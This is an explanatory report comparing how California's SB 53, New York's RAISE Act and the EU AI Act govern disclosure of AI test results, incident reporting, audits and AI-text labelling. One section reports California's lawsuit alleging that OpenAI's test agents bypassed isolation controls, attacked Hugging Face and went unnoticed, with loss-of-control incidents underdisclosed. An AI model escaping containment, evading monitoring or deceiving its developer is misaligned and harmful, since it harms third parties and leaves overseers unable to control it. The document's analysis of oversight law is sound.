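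| Large developer | Spent over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Transparency report for each model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Every year, with a redacted report published | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
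| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

For readers of evaluation reports, the audit is the biggest loss. Every year, an outsider would have examined the company's records and published something about them, although the audit would have tested the company's compliance with the law, not the accuracy of its benchmark scores. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposal to bring back independent audits, this time by state-licensed auditors.

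The amended act differs slightly from SB 53. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), a developer needs the regulator's agreement to provide internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. In California, it only has to tell the regulator in writing, though Cooley describes the two laws' rules on these summaries as matching. New York also requires developers to describe their safety frameworks "in detail", a phrase that isn't in California's law.

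The New York law is close to taking effect. The state's new regulatory office has opened registration for large developers, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act bans misleading statements by all frontier developers but penalizes only large ones for making them.

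### California's suit over OpenAI's safety assurances

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents carried out in July on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and, by the state's account, involved about 700 agents.

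The dispute is partly about what OpenAI had told the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly described its experimental tests as strictly controlled and constantly overseen, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to the complaint, for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint's introduction paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, so a reader who wants to judge them needs the original wording and its date.

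In a report on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. That admission doesn't settle whether OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate or misled anyone about them. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and they are not court findings.

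OpenAI has responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company also pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and stronger safeguards. These are reasons to credit OpenAI for what it did after July, but they don't answer the charge about what it had said before then.

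According to the state, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts use the same definition of an incident, the public heard about at most a third of them. The counts depend on that definition, because one escaped test run could count as one incident or several. Some incidents may also have been trivial.

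SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of those incidents. The California State Assembly describes a late change to SB 53 that narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Similarly, under New York's definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a website and injured nobody could therefore fall outside both laws.

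The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. An SB 53 violation could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws. It also covers deceptive practices unrelated to catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a false benchmark claim in an advertisement. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Eighty violations by each of the two defendants would total $400,000, but if a court counted a million misled users as separate violations, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion per defendant.

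Bonta's office issued an investigative subpoena in September and alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, even an attorney general with subpoena power, which ordinary readers lack, can have trouble finding out what happened in a test.

### What the EU regulator sees

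The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It sets basic duties for developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

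The Act comes much closer than SB 53 to requiring the details behind a score, but it sends them to the regulator.

| Information | Regulator | Companies that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer tested the model, and the results | On request | Not required | Not required |
| What the model can and can't do, and how to integrate it | On request | Yes | Not required |
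| Summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model Report under the Code of Practice | Yes | Not required | Sometimes, as a summary |

For models with systemic risk, the file on testing must cover the results, the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare this file.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories prepare a Model Report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. They normally give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release the model, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

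The Model Report must describe the tests of systemic risk and their results, and include reports from independent evaluators or explain why there are none. It must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public reports that Reed and colleagues examined contained no such samples from their chemical and biological tests.

Five samples show what a test is like but are a weak check on its grading. If the grader wrongly accepted 10% of the answers, five random samples would include at least one of those mistakes only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The Code allows the AI Office to ask for more than five samples, and it would need 29 for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake.

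Signatories release only a summary of the Model Report to the public, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details. The Code encourages them to consider publishing more of their model documentation.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in reply to a request. Companies therefore have good reason to keep accurate test records. Readers benefit indirectly, but they can't use the records to check a score themselves because confidentiality rules protect much of what the Commission receives.

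### When AI-generated text needs a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on "matters of public interest", to disclose that use. This duty covers how the text was written, not the tests it describes. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text or it has gone through editorial control, and someone also takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

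The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Article 50(4) kept its original date of August 2. The Omnibus also allowed extra time for Article 50(2), which requires makers of AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output.

Article 50(4) could cover a system card. A chapter on whether a model helps people make biological weapons is plausibly about a matter of public interest, and the Act can apply to an American company if people in the EU use the AI's output. A launch post that mainly advertises coding scores is a weaker case. Most cards are probably exempt, though, because a company doesn't have to label a chapter that a model drafted if an employee reviews it and the company takes responsibility for it.

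The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An engineer who compares every number with the test logs has clearly reviewed the text, but a manager who skims it for typos may not have. The company also doesn't have to publish the reviewer's name or what they checked.

The same rule can apply to commentators. It doesn't cover hobby bloggers, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use of AI. It is more likely to cover a paid newsletter or a news site, especially one that publishes model output nobody has read. The label on gentic.news's article about Mythos Preview is an example of the kind of disclosure the rule requires.

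A reader can infer very little from a missing label. A person may have written the text, or a model may have written it and an editor approved it. The rule may also not cover the publisher, or the publisher may be breaking it.

### One coding score under each law

Meta's claim that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE is an ordinary benchmark claim. Suppose the model is large enough for all these laws to apply.

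| Law | What Meta must show a reader | What the authorities can get |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing, unless the score is part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, and then only a summary | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, plus anything the new office requires by regulation |
| EU AI Act | Nothing about the score | Test methods and results, and access to run its own tests |
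| EU Code of Practice | Nothing, since Meta declined to sign | From signatories, a Model Report focused on systemic risk |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Nothing, but the claim must not be deceptive | Evidence, through an investigation or a lawsuit |

Meta named its harness, its effort setting and the source of its rivals' scores, though none of these laws required it to tell readers any of that. It could probably have published the 75.4% alone without breaking them. The laws also don't require it to publish the spread between its runs.

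One can reasonably argue for leaving ordinary scores out of these laws. A customer who doubts a coding score can try the model on real work before paying much for it, and a wrong score won't kill anyone. Legislators also can't easily write testing rules that will still make sense as benchmarks change.

This argument doesn't work for tests of dangerous abilities, which few readers can or should run themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish results from its risk assessments, but a summary can leave out details needed to interpret a result, such as OpenAI's use of the easier virology test for o3. A summary that omitted the test's version could still comply with SB 53, unless the omission made it materially misleading.

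New York could fix part of this without a new law. The state legislature gave the new office power to consider additional publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could require companies to disclose the version, harness, grader, number of attempts and exclusions for every test they cite in a risk summary. Companies already have this information, and they could still redact anything dangerous under the existing rule. They could respond by citing fewer tests, so the office would also have to make them list every test they relied on.
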